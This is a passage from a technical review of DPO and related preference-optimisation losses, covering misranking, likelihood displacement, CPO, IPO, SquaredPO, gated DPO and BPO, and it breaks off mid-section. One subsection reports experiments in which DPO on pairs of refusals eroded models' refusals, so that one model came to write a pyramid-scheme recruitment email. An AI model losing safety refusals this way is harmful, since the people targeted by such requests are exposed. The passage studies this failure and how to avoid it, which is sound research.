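That correction is suspiciously small. At β = 0.1, it implies an average reward gap of 0.02, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that only 50.5% of raters prefer the better answer. ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled this dataset, probably scores answers on a different scale from Bradley–Terry rewards. If 75% of raters preferred the better answer in every pair, the correction would be 11. Assuming normally distributed log-odds, the target policy would then misrank about 37% of pairs, or about 28% if 90% of raters agreed.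 Misranking would still be common, but less so than Yang and colleagues report.

Their proof that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives in such cases has the flaw noted earlier: it treats all labels as agreeing. It starts from the target policy, slightly raises the odds of a misranked preferred answer, and finds that the DPO loss falls. But the loss on the opposing labels rises, and at the target policy, where σ(β · margin) = p, the two effects cancel:

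```
p · σ(−β · margin)  =  (1−p) · σ(β · margin)
```

The proof also never uses the fact that the target policy misranks the pair, so the same steps would show that the objectives differ for correctly ranked pairs too. Yang and colleagues say the objectives agree for those pairs.

If the labels for each pair all favour the same answer, DPO and RLHF with the true reward have different optima for every pair, whichever way the target policy ranks it. DPO's exact minimum then ranks every training pair correctly, provided the model can fit them all, so a wrong ranking can remain only if training stops short of that minimum. Yang and colleagues call the region where this happens an "undesirable solution space". It contains policies that have raised the odds of the preferred answer but still give a higher probability to the other one.

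### What RLHF shares and what is specific to DPO

The target policy's misrankings come from the KL penalty, so RLHF has them too. Yang and colleagues describe them as the correct trade-off for RLHF's objective. A lower β or a better reference policy would help both methods.

In practice, RLHF may be no better than DPO at correcting rankings. PPO would almost never sample the exact answers in a preference dataset, so it cannot directly put them in the right order. This fits Chen and colleagues' measurements, where the two RLHF models scored slightly lower than the two DPO models.

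The fading weight on individual policy log-ratios is specific to DPO. A reward model's logistic loss fades in a similar way, but it depends on differences in reward, not on how far the policy has moved. Shi and colleagues note that the two methods can share a solution but approach it differently and at different speeds. The fading weight is one such difference, and it can leave DPO short of the shared solution without changing what that solution is.

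### Adding a constraint

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), changes the target. It adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for preferring the labelled answer, with a strength γ, which leads to the loss

```
CPO loss = −log σ( β · margin − γ · [ 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) ] )
```

With the extra term, the loss becomes small only at a larger margin. A sufficiently large γ provably makes the optimal policy rank every training pair correctly.

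The formula can't be used literally with whole answers. If each token has a probability of one half, a 100-token answer has a probability of about 10^−30, so the extra term would be around 10^30. A working implementation presumably rescales these probabilities. The derivation also replaces the optimal policy's probabilities with the reference policy's. The error bound for this step requires γ to be below β/5.4, even in the most favourable case. The experiments use a γ of 0.25, so β would have to exceed 1.36.

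On Llama 3 8B Instruct, CPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO scored 28.9%. However, Liu and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on the same dataset and reported 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 33.1% on Arena-Hard. Both scores are higher than CPO's, so Yang and colleagues' DPO baseline may have been weak.

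CPO's advantage over DPO was larger when the reference policy was deliberately made worse by fine-tuning it on the dispreferred answers from part of the dataset. The rest of the dataset was then used for training with DPO or CPO.

| Data used to spoil the reference | Pairs the target policy misranks | DPO win rate | CPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
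| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

These are also length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, but with GPT-4.1 as the judge. CPO led by 8 to 12 points, compared with its 1.5-point lead with the intact reference under the earlier judge. This supports the idea that a bad reference policy limits DPO's performance.

Another test suggests that correcting the rankings is not the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues set every negative reference log-ratio in DPO to zero, which removes the obstacle c directly. This version reached 23.9%, while CPO reached 34.0% under the same judge. Most of that difference must come from something else in CPO's extra term, such as how it weights the pairs.

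### Newer models

Recent studies show that DPO can improve rankings considerably when the test pairs resemble the training pairs, as in Gopalan and colleagues' in-domain experiments.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) reports a related measurement for Qwen3-8B, using human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. Raters chose version A, version B or a tie, and DPO treated their choice as preferred and the other two options as dispreferred. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 40.3% to 49.5% after two epochs in one condition, and from 36.5% to 54.4% in the other. Three more epochs added less than 2 points in either condition. If the options were short verdicts rather than full answers, the reference policy's errors would have been small in log-probability and so comparatively easy to correct.

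Neither study reports an idealised score, so the remaining errors could come from training or from disagreement among the raters.

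## Why preferred answers can become less likely as the loss falls

With one label per comparison, the DPO loss keeps falling however large the margin gets, so the final margin depends partly on when training stops. The loss also doesn't determine how the margin grows. In many runs both answers become less likely, and the margin grows because the dispreferred answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

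### How fast the margin grows

In the simplest case, gradient descent adjusts the margin m itself in small steps. Write t for the number of steps times the learning rate, and start from m = 0. Then

```
dm/dt = β · σ(−βm)
βm + e^(βm) = β²t + 1            (exact solution)
m ≈ log(β²t) / β                 (for large t)
```

| t | Margin at β = 0.1 | Margin at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
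| 1,000 | 21.8 | 11.0 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 15.6 |
| 100,000 | 69.0 | 20.3 |

The margin grows more and more slowly but never stops growing. At β = 0.1, every tenfold increase in training adds about 23 to it, which multiplies the odds by ten billion.

A larger β should keep the policy closer to the reference policy, and in the long run it does. At t = 100, however, the policy with β = 0.5 has moved further than the one with β = 0.1, because β also scales the gradient. (Optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, which weakens this effect.)

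No single stopping time is right for every pair. At β = 0.1, stopping at t ≈ 310 leaves a margin of 11, which is correct if 75% of raters would prefer the labelled answer. The correct margin would be 4 if 60% would prefer it and 22 if 90% would, but with only one label per pair, the three cases can't be distinguished from the data. A real network changes many margins at once through shared parameters, so these times don't apply to it, but its loss also has no minimum at any finite margins as long as it can fit all the labels.

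Collecting more than one label per pair doesn't always help. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a pair where the true share of raters preferring one answer is 80%. Three raters would all pick that answer about half the time, and the observed share would again be 100%.

RLHF has the same problem in its first stage, because the reward model also minimises a logistic loss. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected because reward models in practice underfit such labels. The reward gap is finite when reward training stops, and the second stage turns it into a margin equal to the gap divided by β. A larger β therefore always means a smaller margin, whereas in DPO the effect of β depends on how long training lasts.

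### A loss with a finite margin

Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three answers, a, b and c, and a policy with one adjustable score for each. The data compared each pair once, with a beating b, b beating c, and a beating c. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. Although the reference policy was uniform, DPO ended with all the probability on a at every β they tried.

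They also point out that DPO pushes the probability of any answer that never wins towards zero. Such answers are common in real data, because most answers appear in only one comparison and half of those lose it.

Their alternative, IPO, starts from a different objective. RLHF's reward corresponds to the log-odds of a preference, which are infinite when raters are unanimous. IPO instead maximises the share of raters who prefer the policy's answer, minus the same KL penalty. A share can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some force. For labelled pairs, this leads to a squared loss:

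```
IPO loss = average over comparisons of ( margin − 1/(2β) )²
```

At β = 0.1 the target margin is 5, which changes the odds 148-fold. In the three-answer example, the margins can't all equal 1/(2β), because the margin of a over c is the sum of the other two. The best fit puts adjacent scores 1/(3β) apart. This gives probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% at β = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at β = 0.1. So β again controls how far the policy moves, as it did in Azar and colleagues' runs.

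The drawback of IPO is that its optimum differs from the target policy of the DPO theorem, even with perfect data. If a share p of the labels on an isolated pair favours one answer, the optimal margin is (2p − 1)/(2β) for IPO and log(p/(1−p))/β for DPO. At p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, IPO shifts the odds by a factor of 2.7 and DPO by a factor of 58.

### The same loss for opposite outcomes

A finite margin still doesn't determine where the probability goes. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.20 and the dispreferred one 0.10, and consider two policies that training might produce at β = 0.1:

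| | Preferred | Dispreferred | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.616 |
| Policy B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.616 |

Both policies have a margin of log 5. Policy A more than doubles the probability of the preferred answer. Policy B halves it and moves 0.19 of probability to answers that nobody compared. The two policies have the same DPO loss and the same IPO loss, because both losses depend only on the margin.

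Policy B is an instance of likelihood displacement, in which preferred answers lose probability during training while the margin grows.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace this freedom to the derivation of DPO. They prove that the same loss follows from a second objective, in which the KL penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Each answer adds a term t·log t to the penalty, where t is its trained probability divided by its reference probability. This term is lowest at t = 1/e, not at t = 1. In the full KL divergence, lowering t to 1/e for some answers means raising it for others, which increases the total penalty. If the penalty leaves out those other answers, their increase no longer counts, so the total falls. At any optimum of the second objective, every answer in the dataset therefore has at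 most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability, provided that some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

This result shows that the loss permits displacement, but not that training must produce it. The original objective leads to the same loss and doesn't have this defect. Many policies have the same margins, and the way gradient steps change the model's parameters determines which one it ends up with.

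### Unequal gradients are not enough

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, offer one explanation for why training favours suppression. They differentiate the loss with respect to each answer's ratio of trained to reference probability:

```
gradient for preferred / gradient for dispreferred  =  ratio for dispreferred / ratio for preferred
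```

The left side compares the sizes of the gradients. At policy B the ratios are 0.1 and 0.5, so the dispreferred answer's gradient is five times as large as the preferred answer's. This imbalance grows with the margin. Feng and colleagues conclude, without running experiments, that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad answers faster than it teaches the model to produce good ones.

The gradient imbalance explains a slow rise in the preferred answer's probability better than a fall, because both gradients point in the intended direction and the preferred answer should still become somewhat more likely. The imbalance also disappears when the gradients are taken with respect to the two log-probabilities, since they are then equal in size and opposite in sign.

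Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, prove that in one simple case the preferred answer can't fall at all. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and its output layer scores each possible next token by multiplying this vector with a vector for the token. Suppose both answers are single tokens and training changes only the output layer, on a single pair. The log-probability of the preferred token then changes at a rate proportional to

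```
1 − π(preferred) + π(dispreferred)
```

which is never negative. For displacement to occur, something else has to tie the answers together.

A small experiment in *3D-Properties* by Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) fits this. They trained a three-layer network on four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the comparisons. The preferred answers first gained probability, peaking at about 0.6 in the most favourable setting, then lost it while the two unseen answers gained probability. Unlike the model in the proof, this network has hidden layers that training can change.

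### Pushing away from a similar answer

A model with a single hidden number shows how shared representations can make a preferred answer less likely. Let h measure how negative the reply should be, and let the scores before the softmax be 3 + h for "No", 2h for "Never" and −h for "Yes". Raters prefer "No" to "Never". Because "Never" is the stronger negative, its score rises faster with h, so the margin between the two can increase only if h falls.

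| h | No | Never | Yes | Margin | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.644 |
| −1 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.598 |
| −2 | 0.27 | 0.002 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.554 |

The loss falls at every step, but the probability of "No" rises slightly and then collapses. Most of the probability ends up on "Yes", the opposite of what raters chose.

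Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. Using prompts that ask whether the model would make a certain statement, they trained briefly on the preferred tokens, then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with one pair of single-token answers. They repeated this ten times per setting with different prompts. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training.

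| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, No with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of yes |

Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, or the supervised training before DPO. The first two are unlikely to explain displacement when the model trains on a single prompt with one-token answers. Razin and colleagues also found displacement without the supervised stage, though tokens with opposite meanings gained probability in fewer cases.

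The most dramatic case was partly temporary. In the OLMo-1B runs, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 nearly all the probability had moved to "no" and to "No" with a leading space, which a user would read as the same answer.

IPO did not prevent displacement. With OLMo-1B, it lowered the probability of "No" from 0.88 to 0.01 and raised the probabilities of "Yes" and "Sure". This is less surprising given that β was 0.01, which sets IPO's target margin at 50. With larger values of β, the log-probabilities barely changed, so raising β would probably limit displacement by limiting all changes in probability.

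### A score for similar pairs

Real answers have many tokens, and each token position has its own hidden embedding. Write H_w for the sum of these embeddings over the preferred answer and H_l for the sum over the dispreferred one. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

```
CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w
```

Training toward the preferred answer raises its log-probability roughly in proportion to H_w · H_w, while training away from the dispreferred answer lowers that same log-probability roughly in proportion to H_w · H_l. The score is the second product minus the first, so a high score means the lowering effect is stronger. If H_w = (3, 1) and H_l = (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3, and the preferred answer should become less likely. If H_l = (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4, and it should become more likely.

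The derivation treats the hidden embeddings as freely adjustable and sets some coefficients to one. In the models and datasets Razin and colleagues checked, just over 69% of those coefficients are positive on average, so the score is an approximation that needs testing.

The score predicted displacement well. Researchers sorted the pairs in two general preference datasets by score, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, and trained on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, training on higher-scoring subsets lowered the preferred answers' log-probability more for every model, while training on the lowest-scoring subsets raised it. Two simpler measures, the number of edits that turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict displacement.

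The score depends partly on answer length. Hidden embeddings of different answers nearly always point in broadly similar directions, so a long dispreferred answer adds many positive terms to H_w · H_l. In high-scoring pairs, the dispreferred answer therefore tends to be longer than the preferred one. Razin and colleagues use a length-normalised version of the score when they filter data.

### Training on refusals that reduces refusals

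In their most consequential experiment, they took about 370 unsafe training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals, and had each model write two answers per prompt. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both answers were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one. One epoch of DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rate fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

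In over 70% of the preference pairs, both answers were refusals. Such a pair contains no information about whether to refuse, but DPO still lowers the probability of the less preferred refusal, which makes the other refusal less likely too. In one example, both of Llama's original answers declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email.

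This problem is worse because the loss has no minimum at any finite margin. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random. When the winner is random, the true preference share is 1/2 and the correct margin is zero, so an ideal policy would not change the relative probability of the two responses. But with a single label, the loss keeps falling as the margin between two refusals grows, even though nobody ranked them.

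They compared several remedies:

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT, preferred log-probability | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, preferred log-probability | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell |
| DPO plus a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose |
| DPO on human-labelled answers from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

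The supervised term directly rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the preferred answer. Adding it stopped the fall in both log-probability and refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusals more. The remaining pairs mostly contrast a refusal with a compliant answer, which is the distinction the training was supposed to teach.

The filter, however, keeps only 5% of the 370 pairs, or about 18. Keeping up to 15% worked equally well, but with more than that, refusals fell again. The filtered runs were also much shorter, since 18 pairs don't fill one batch of 32, while the full set fills about 12. Training on 18 random pairs would show how much of the benefit comes from stopping early. The human-labelled pairs, which each contrast a refusal with a non-refusal, also support the role of contrast and don't have this problem of size. However, their answers came from other models,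 and the learning rate was lower.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that filtering discards any useful information in similar pairs. Their method, ComPO, uses those pairs without a margin loss. It makes small random changes to the output layer and checks whether each change raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the dispreferred one's, which a margin alone doesn't show. It then combines the successes and failures into an update. They report better results than existing direct methods on five model families, with changes in the pairs' probabilities that are consistent with less displacement. However, a pair of refusals with a randomly chosen winner contains no preference to learn.

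### The squeezing effect

Similarity explains why lowering the probability of one answer also lowers that of another, while Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect explains which answers gain. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) describes this effect and reproduces it in a simple classifier. A gradient step that lowers one option in a softmax raises the score of every other option in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most.

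If four options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, pushing down the last one with a step of size 1 changes them to 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The last option loses less than 0.01, but the leading option gains 0.10, almost all of it from the two middle options, which the step did not target. Pushing down the leading option instead would have spread its probability over all the others, so the damage to untargeted answers comes from suppressing ones that were already unlikely.

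If both answers are single tokens after the same prompt, DPO's upward push on the preferred one cancels this effect exactly, which is why the preferred token's probability could not fall in Razin and colleagues' proof. Longer answers diverge at the first token that differs. After that, the model predicts the dispreferred answer's tokens in contexts that never occur in the preferred answer, so nothing cancels the downward push.

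Mouiche and Bahi measured this effect for Pythia-410M on Anthropic's dialogue data. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 11.9 and of dispreferred answers by 26.4. The log-probability of unrelated answers fell by 27.6, more than that of the answers DPO was meant to suppress, while that of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.9. The effect varied widely between models. On the same data, the log-probability of preferred answers fell by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.1 for LLaMA-7B.

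### Two remedies from 2026

Mouiche and Bahi propose to weaken the downward push once a dispreferred answer has become unlikely. They multiply its log-ratio in the loss by a gate g between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the answer's average probability per token drops below a threshold of about 0.10:

```
gated loss = −log σ( β · [ log-ratio of preferred − g · log-ratio of dispreferred ] )
```

The loss then no longer depends on the margin alone. With g fixed at 0.5, policy A from the earlier table has a loss of 0.632 and policy B has 0.671, so the policy that makes the preferred answer more likely has the lower loss. As g approaches zero, the loss can be reduced only by making the preferred answer more likely, much as in supervised training. The guarantee about the target odds no longer applies.

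With gating, the log-probability of preferred answers on Pythia-410M rose by 1.2 instead of falling by 11.9, and that of unrelated answers fell by 1.4 instead of 27.6. The margin shrank from 14.5 to 8.5. Gating made the preferred answers more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Cal-DPO, which pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed values, also raised their log-probability on Pythia, by 1.0, without a gate. With IPO, it fell by 1.0.

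The evidence that the answers improved is weaker. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%, but the comparisons all used the same 30 prompts. Each win rate therefore has a standard error of about 9 points, and the 32 results aren't independent.

Pipano and colleagues change the penalty instead. They replace the KL divergence with other measures of the form "average of f(t) under the reference policy", where t is again the ratio of trained to reference probability. Earlier work had required f to be convex. They show that this is unnecessary as long as the slope of f goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero, which keeps every answer's probability above zero. To resist displacement, f must also have its minimum at t = 1 or higher, so that the penalty stops rewarding a fall. Their choice, f(t) = (log t)²/2, satisfies both conditions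 and gives a loss called SquaredPO:

```
SquaredPO loss = −log σ( β · [ log(t_w)/t_w − log(t_l)/t_l ] )
```

They prove that the second condition is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. For the policies in the earlier table, SquaredPO's loss at β = 0.1 is 0.61 for policy A and 0.11 for policy B. The loss strongly favours B, the displaced policy, because dividing by t_l makes the loss fall sharply when the dispreferred answer is suppressed. Raising the preferred answer above 2.7 times its reference probability also doesn't reduce the loss any further, because log(t)/t peaks there.

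Pipano and colleagues nevertheless found less displacement when they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. Preferred answers still lost probability, but far less than with DPO. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred answers that fell in the first epoch kept falling in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. GPT-4 compared both models with the untrained one:

| Epochs | DPO win rate (%) | SquaredPO win rate (%) |
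|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

Pipano and colleagues attribute the stability to stronger regularisation of answers that have lost probability, but SquaredPO's formula suggests a simpler reason. At their setting of β = 0.01, once the dispreferred answer's log-probability has dropped by 5, the loss on the pair is close to zero, so the pair has little further effect on training. DPO's loss would still be 0.67 after the same drop. A loss that flattens this early protects the model from long training, but a win rate that stays near 51% also means the model hardly improved on its starting point. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so tuning may improve its results.

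### When a fall is harmless

A preferred answer can correctly become less likely during training, because it is only the better of two answers and a good policy may well produce something better than either.

Suppose 54% of raters choose the preferred answer in the earlier table over the dispreferred one. If 52% would choose any of the uncompared answers over the preferred one, and 56% would choose any of them over the dispreferred one, then policy B is exactly the target policy at β = 0.1. If 53% would instead choose the preferred answer over any of the uncompared ones, the target is policy A. The data include only the first comparison, which is the same in both cases, so they can't show which policy is right.

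A fall is also harmless if the probability moves to other wordings of the same answer. When Llama-3-8B's probability of answering "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, variants of "yes" took its place. Long answers can be reworded in even more ways, as in the earlier example of advice about VPN services. Razin and colleagues take DPO's success at general instruction following as a sign that displacement is often benign there.

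A drop in the preferred answer's probability is most dangerous when both answers in a pair share the property that matters and the main alternative lacks it. The clearest case is a pair of refusals, because the most likely alternative to refusing is complying. Long training on a fixed dataset is another warning sign. DPO's win rate declined over four epochs as the probabilities of the preferred summaries kept falling, although ordinary overfitting could have contributed to both declines.

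The log-probability of the preferred answers is, by itself, a poor indicator of whether training has gone wrong. In the filtered safety runs, it fell by 46 for Gemma and 28 for Llama while refusals became more common. The supervised term raised it in both models but improved refusals less. A more reliable way to find out where the probability went is to check the answers the trained model writes, for example by measuring its refusal rate.

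## Losses with the same ideal answer and different trained results

Gating and SquaredPO reduce displacement by changing the target policy. Kim and colleagues keep DPO's target policy and change only the loss, in a method called Bregman preference optimization (BPO). They reason that if training never quite reaches the optimum, the policy it produces depends on the loss, so training with a different loss that has the same optimum may produce a better policy.

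### Matching a ratio

Suppose a share p of raters prefers the first of two answers. The raters' odds against that answer are (1−p)/p, and the odds implied by the policy are

```
R = exp( −β · margin )
```

At DPO's optimum the two are equal. BPO therefore treats preference training as the estimation of a ratio, a standard problem in statistics, and measures the error with a Bregman divergence. This takes a convex function h, draws its tangent at the estimate R, and measures how far the tangent lies below h at the true ratio:

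```
error = h(true ratio) − h(R) − h′(R) · (true ratio − R)
```

If h is strictly convex, the error is zero only when R is correct.

A dataset contains labels, not shares, so the true ratio is unknown. It appears together with the policy in only one term, h′(R)·(1−p)/p. Labels that favour the first answer make up a share p of the total, so this term contributes (1−p)·h′(R) to the average. Averaging h′(R) over the opposite labels, which make up the remaining 1−p, gives the same amount. In those labels the two answers trade places and R becomes 1/R. Up to a constant, the loss for one comparison is therefore

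```
loss = R · h′(R) − h(R) − h′(1/R)
```

Different choices of h give different losses. Two of these losses, KLIEP (the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure) and LSIF (least-squares importance fitting), take their names from the statistics of ratio estimation.

| Loss | Formula for one comparison |
|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + R) |
| KLIEP | R + log R |
| LSIF | R² − 2/R |
| Basu's power, with a setting λ | R^(1+λ) − (1 + 1/λ) · R^(−λ) |

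Basu's power loss becomes KLIEP as λ approaches 0 and LSIF at λ = 1. Kim and colleagues divide the loss by 4(1+λ), so that its gradient is the same size as DPO's at the start of training, and call the result scaled Basu's power (SBA). At λ = −0.5, SBA simplifies to the square root of R, the exponential loss used in boosting algorithms.

### How much each pair counts

For a single comparison, every loss in the family pushes towards a larger margin. Kim and colleagues prove that the choice of h affects only the size of that push. A training batch adds up the pushes from many comparisons, so changing their sizes can change the direction of the combined step.

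The table shows the size of the push on β · margin.

| Loss | β · margin = −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| SBA, λ = −0.5 | 1.36 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| SBA, λ = 0 (KLIEP) | 2.10 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| SBA, λ = 1 (LSIF) | 13.7 | 0.50 | 1.85 | 13.7 |

DPO's push fades as the margin grows, which is one reason it leaves many wrong rankings uncorrected. KLIEP's push levels off at 0.25, and LSIF's keeps growing. Both push harder than DPO when the policy disagrees with a label, so a wrong label can do more damage.

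Averaging over both possible labels for a pair gives

```
average gradient = V · ( predicted share − p )
```

where V is a positive weight that depends on the margin and on h. For DPO, V is always 1. Because V is never zero, the gradient vanishes only when the predicted share equals p. A model that can set every margin freely therefore has the same optimum under every loss in the family, and this is Kim and colleagues' theorem. It assumes sufficient capacity, comparisons of every pair, and some chance that a rater prefers either answer.

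### Two pairs and one parameter

Take two pairs with true shares of 0.99 and 0.60. A free model ends with β · margin at 4.60 and 0.41, whatever the loss. Now suppose that the model has one parameter d, which sets β · margin to d for the first pair and 2d for the second. If both pairs are equally common, the DPO loss is lowest when

```
[ σ(d) − 0.99 ] + 2 · [ σ(2d) − 0.60 ] = 0
```

For the other losses, each bracket is multiplied by that pair's V.

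| Loss | d | Predicted share (true share 0.99) | Predicted share (true share 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| SBA, λ = −0.5 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| KLIEP | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| LSIF | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

For every loss except DPO, V grows with the size of the predicted margin, so the pair with the larger margin counts more. Here that is the second pair, where the model overstates the preference, so the extra weight pulls d down. If the first pair gets 2d and the second gets d, the order of the losses reverses, with d at 1.16 for DPO, 1.57 for KLIEP and 2.2 for LSIF, so neither KLIEP nor LSIF is consistently more cautious than DPO.

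Small differences in d also produce large differences in the odds. With the original arrangement and β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the first pair's odds by about 440, while LSIF multiplies them by about 84.

The losses can give different trained results even if the model has enough capacity, because training may stop early. Suppose gradient descent adjusts each β · margin directly, using the true shares. DPO and KLIEP (scaled as in SBA) then need about the same number of steps to get 90% of the way to the optimum on the 0.60 pair. On the 0.99 pair, DPO needs almost six times as many steps as KLIEP. At the step where KLIEP gets that far, it predicts a share of 98%, while DPO predicts 94%. Longer training would close this gap, but it would not change the values of d in the table.

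### With one label, the losses no longer share an optimum

A single label per pair violates the theorem's assumption that either answer might win. DPO's loss still can't fall below zero, but KLIEP's has no lower bound, because log R falls towards minus infinity. The power losses with λ above 0 also have no lower bound. For λ between −1 and 0, the power losses approach zero, as DPO's does.

The margin also grows at very different speeds under these losses. In the idealised setting above, with one label, KLIEP's margin eventually grows in proportion to training time, while DPO's grows only with the logarithm of training time. LSIF's margin becomes infinite in a finite time, at which point DPO's β · margin is only about 1.2.

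Kim and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. The unscaled power loss failed to train at λ = 1.2 and above, and BPO's gradients sometimes became very large when R was small. In the dialogue experiments they therefore clipped R to a minimum of 0.01. With ordinary clipping, the loss is flat below that minimum, so a comparison stops contributing once β · margin passes 4.6, which is the correct value when 99% of raters agree. The clipped loss thus has a finite stopping point for single labels, much as IPO does, but it comes from the clipping and not from the theory of BPO.

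### Losses that change the optimum

Several other methods have a different optimum from DPO even with perfect data, although their losses look like small changes to DPO's. The f-DPO family, from *Beyond Reverse KL*, replaces the KL penalty, which changes the target policy. The full version of f-PO, from Han and colleagues, keeps the target but needs a reward model and many answers per prompt. The simplified version for labelled pairs changes the optimum.

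The table gives the optimal odds for two answers that start out equally likely, when 60% of raters prefer the first and β = 0.1.

| Method | Optimal odds for the first answer |
|---|---|
| DPO and every BPO loss | 58 to 1 |
| f-DPO with a KL(π_ref ‖ π) penalty | 8.2 to 1 |
| Simplified f-PO with the Jeffrey divergence | 10 to 1 |
| EXO on labelled pairs | about 1,000,000 to 1 |
| IPO | 2.7 to 1 |

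(Kim and colleagues reach the right conclusion about the Jeffrey divergence with a faulty argument. Their equation for the optimum predicts a share of about 35% when raters split evenly, although by symmetry it must be 50%. The figure in the table comes from minimising the loss directly.)

SimPO departs further from DPO by dropping the reference policy, comparing the average log-probability per token, and subtracting a fixed target margin γ from the difference. Its optimum therefore doesn't depend on the reference policy, and the starting model affects the result only through where training begins and how long it lasts.

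These differences don't make the methods worse. DPO's optimum follows from a particular penalty and β, and a user may prefer answers from a policy that stays closer to 60/40. If IPO or SimPO beats DPO, the reason may be a better target. Two BPO losses with unclipped ratios and the true shares have the same target, so a better target can't explain a difference between their results.

### The dialogue results

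Kim and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data for one epoch, using the same starting model, learning rate, batch size and β (0.1) for every loss. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's preferred answers and with the starting model's. Entropy measures how varied the answers are.

| Method | Win rate against preferred answers (%) | Win rate against starting model (%) | Entropy |
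|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.5 | – | 3.51 |
| DPO | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.80 |
| f-DPO, KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 34.5 | 55.5 | 3.35 |
| f-DPO, χ² | 53.5 | 72.0 | 2.37 |
| f-PO, Jensen–Shannon | 54.5 | 76.0 | 2.53 |
| f-PO, policy-to-target KL (EXO) | 49.5 | 70.5 | 2.32 |
| BPO, KLIEP | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.90 |
| BPO, LSIF | 50.5 | 72.5 | 2.91 |
| BPO, SBA | 57.0 | 77.0 | 3.01 |

SBA had the highest win rates and gave more varied answers than DPO. The f-DPO and f-PO variants that had higher win rates than DPO against the preferred answers all had lower entropy than DPO.

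The win rates come from 100 test prompts, and GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders. Each win rate therefore has a standard error between 3.5 points (if the two verdicts on a prompt are independent) and 5 points (if they always agree). SBA's lead of 8.5 points over DPO could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 5 to 7 points, or somewhat less if both models answered the same prompts.

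SBA's score is also the best of eight settings of λ:

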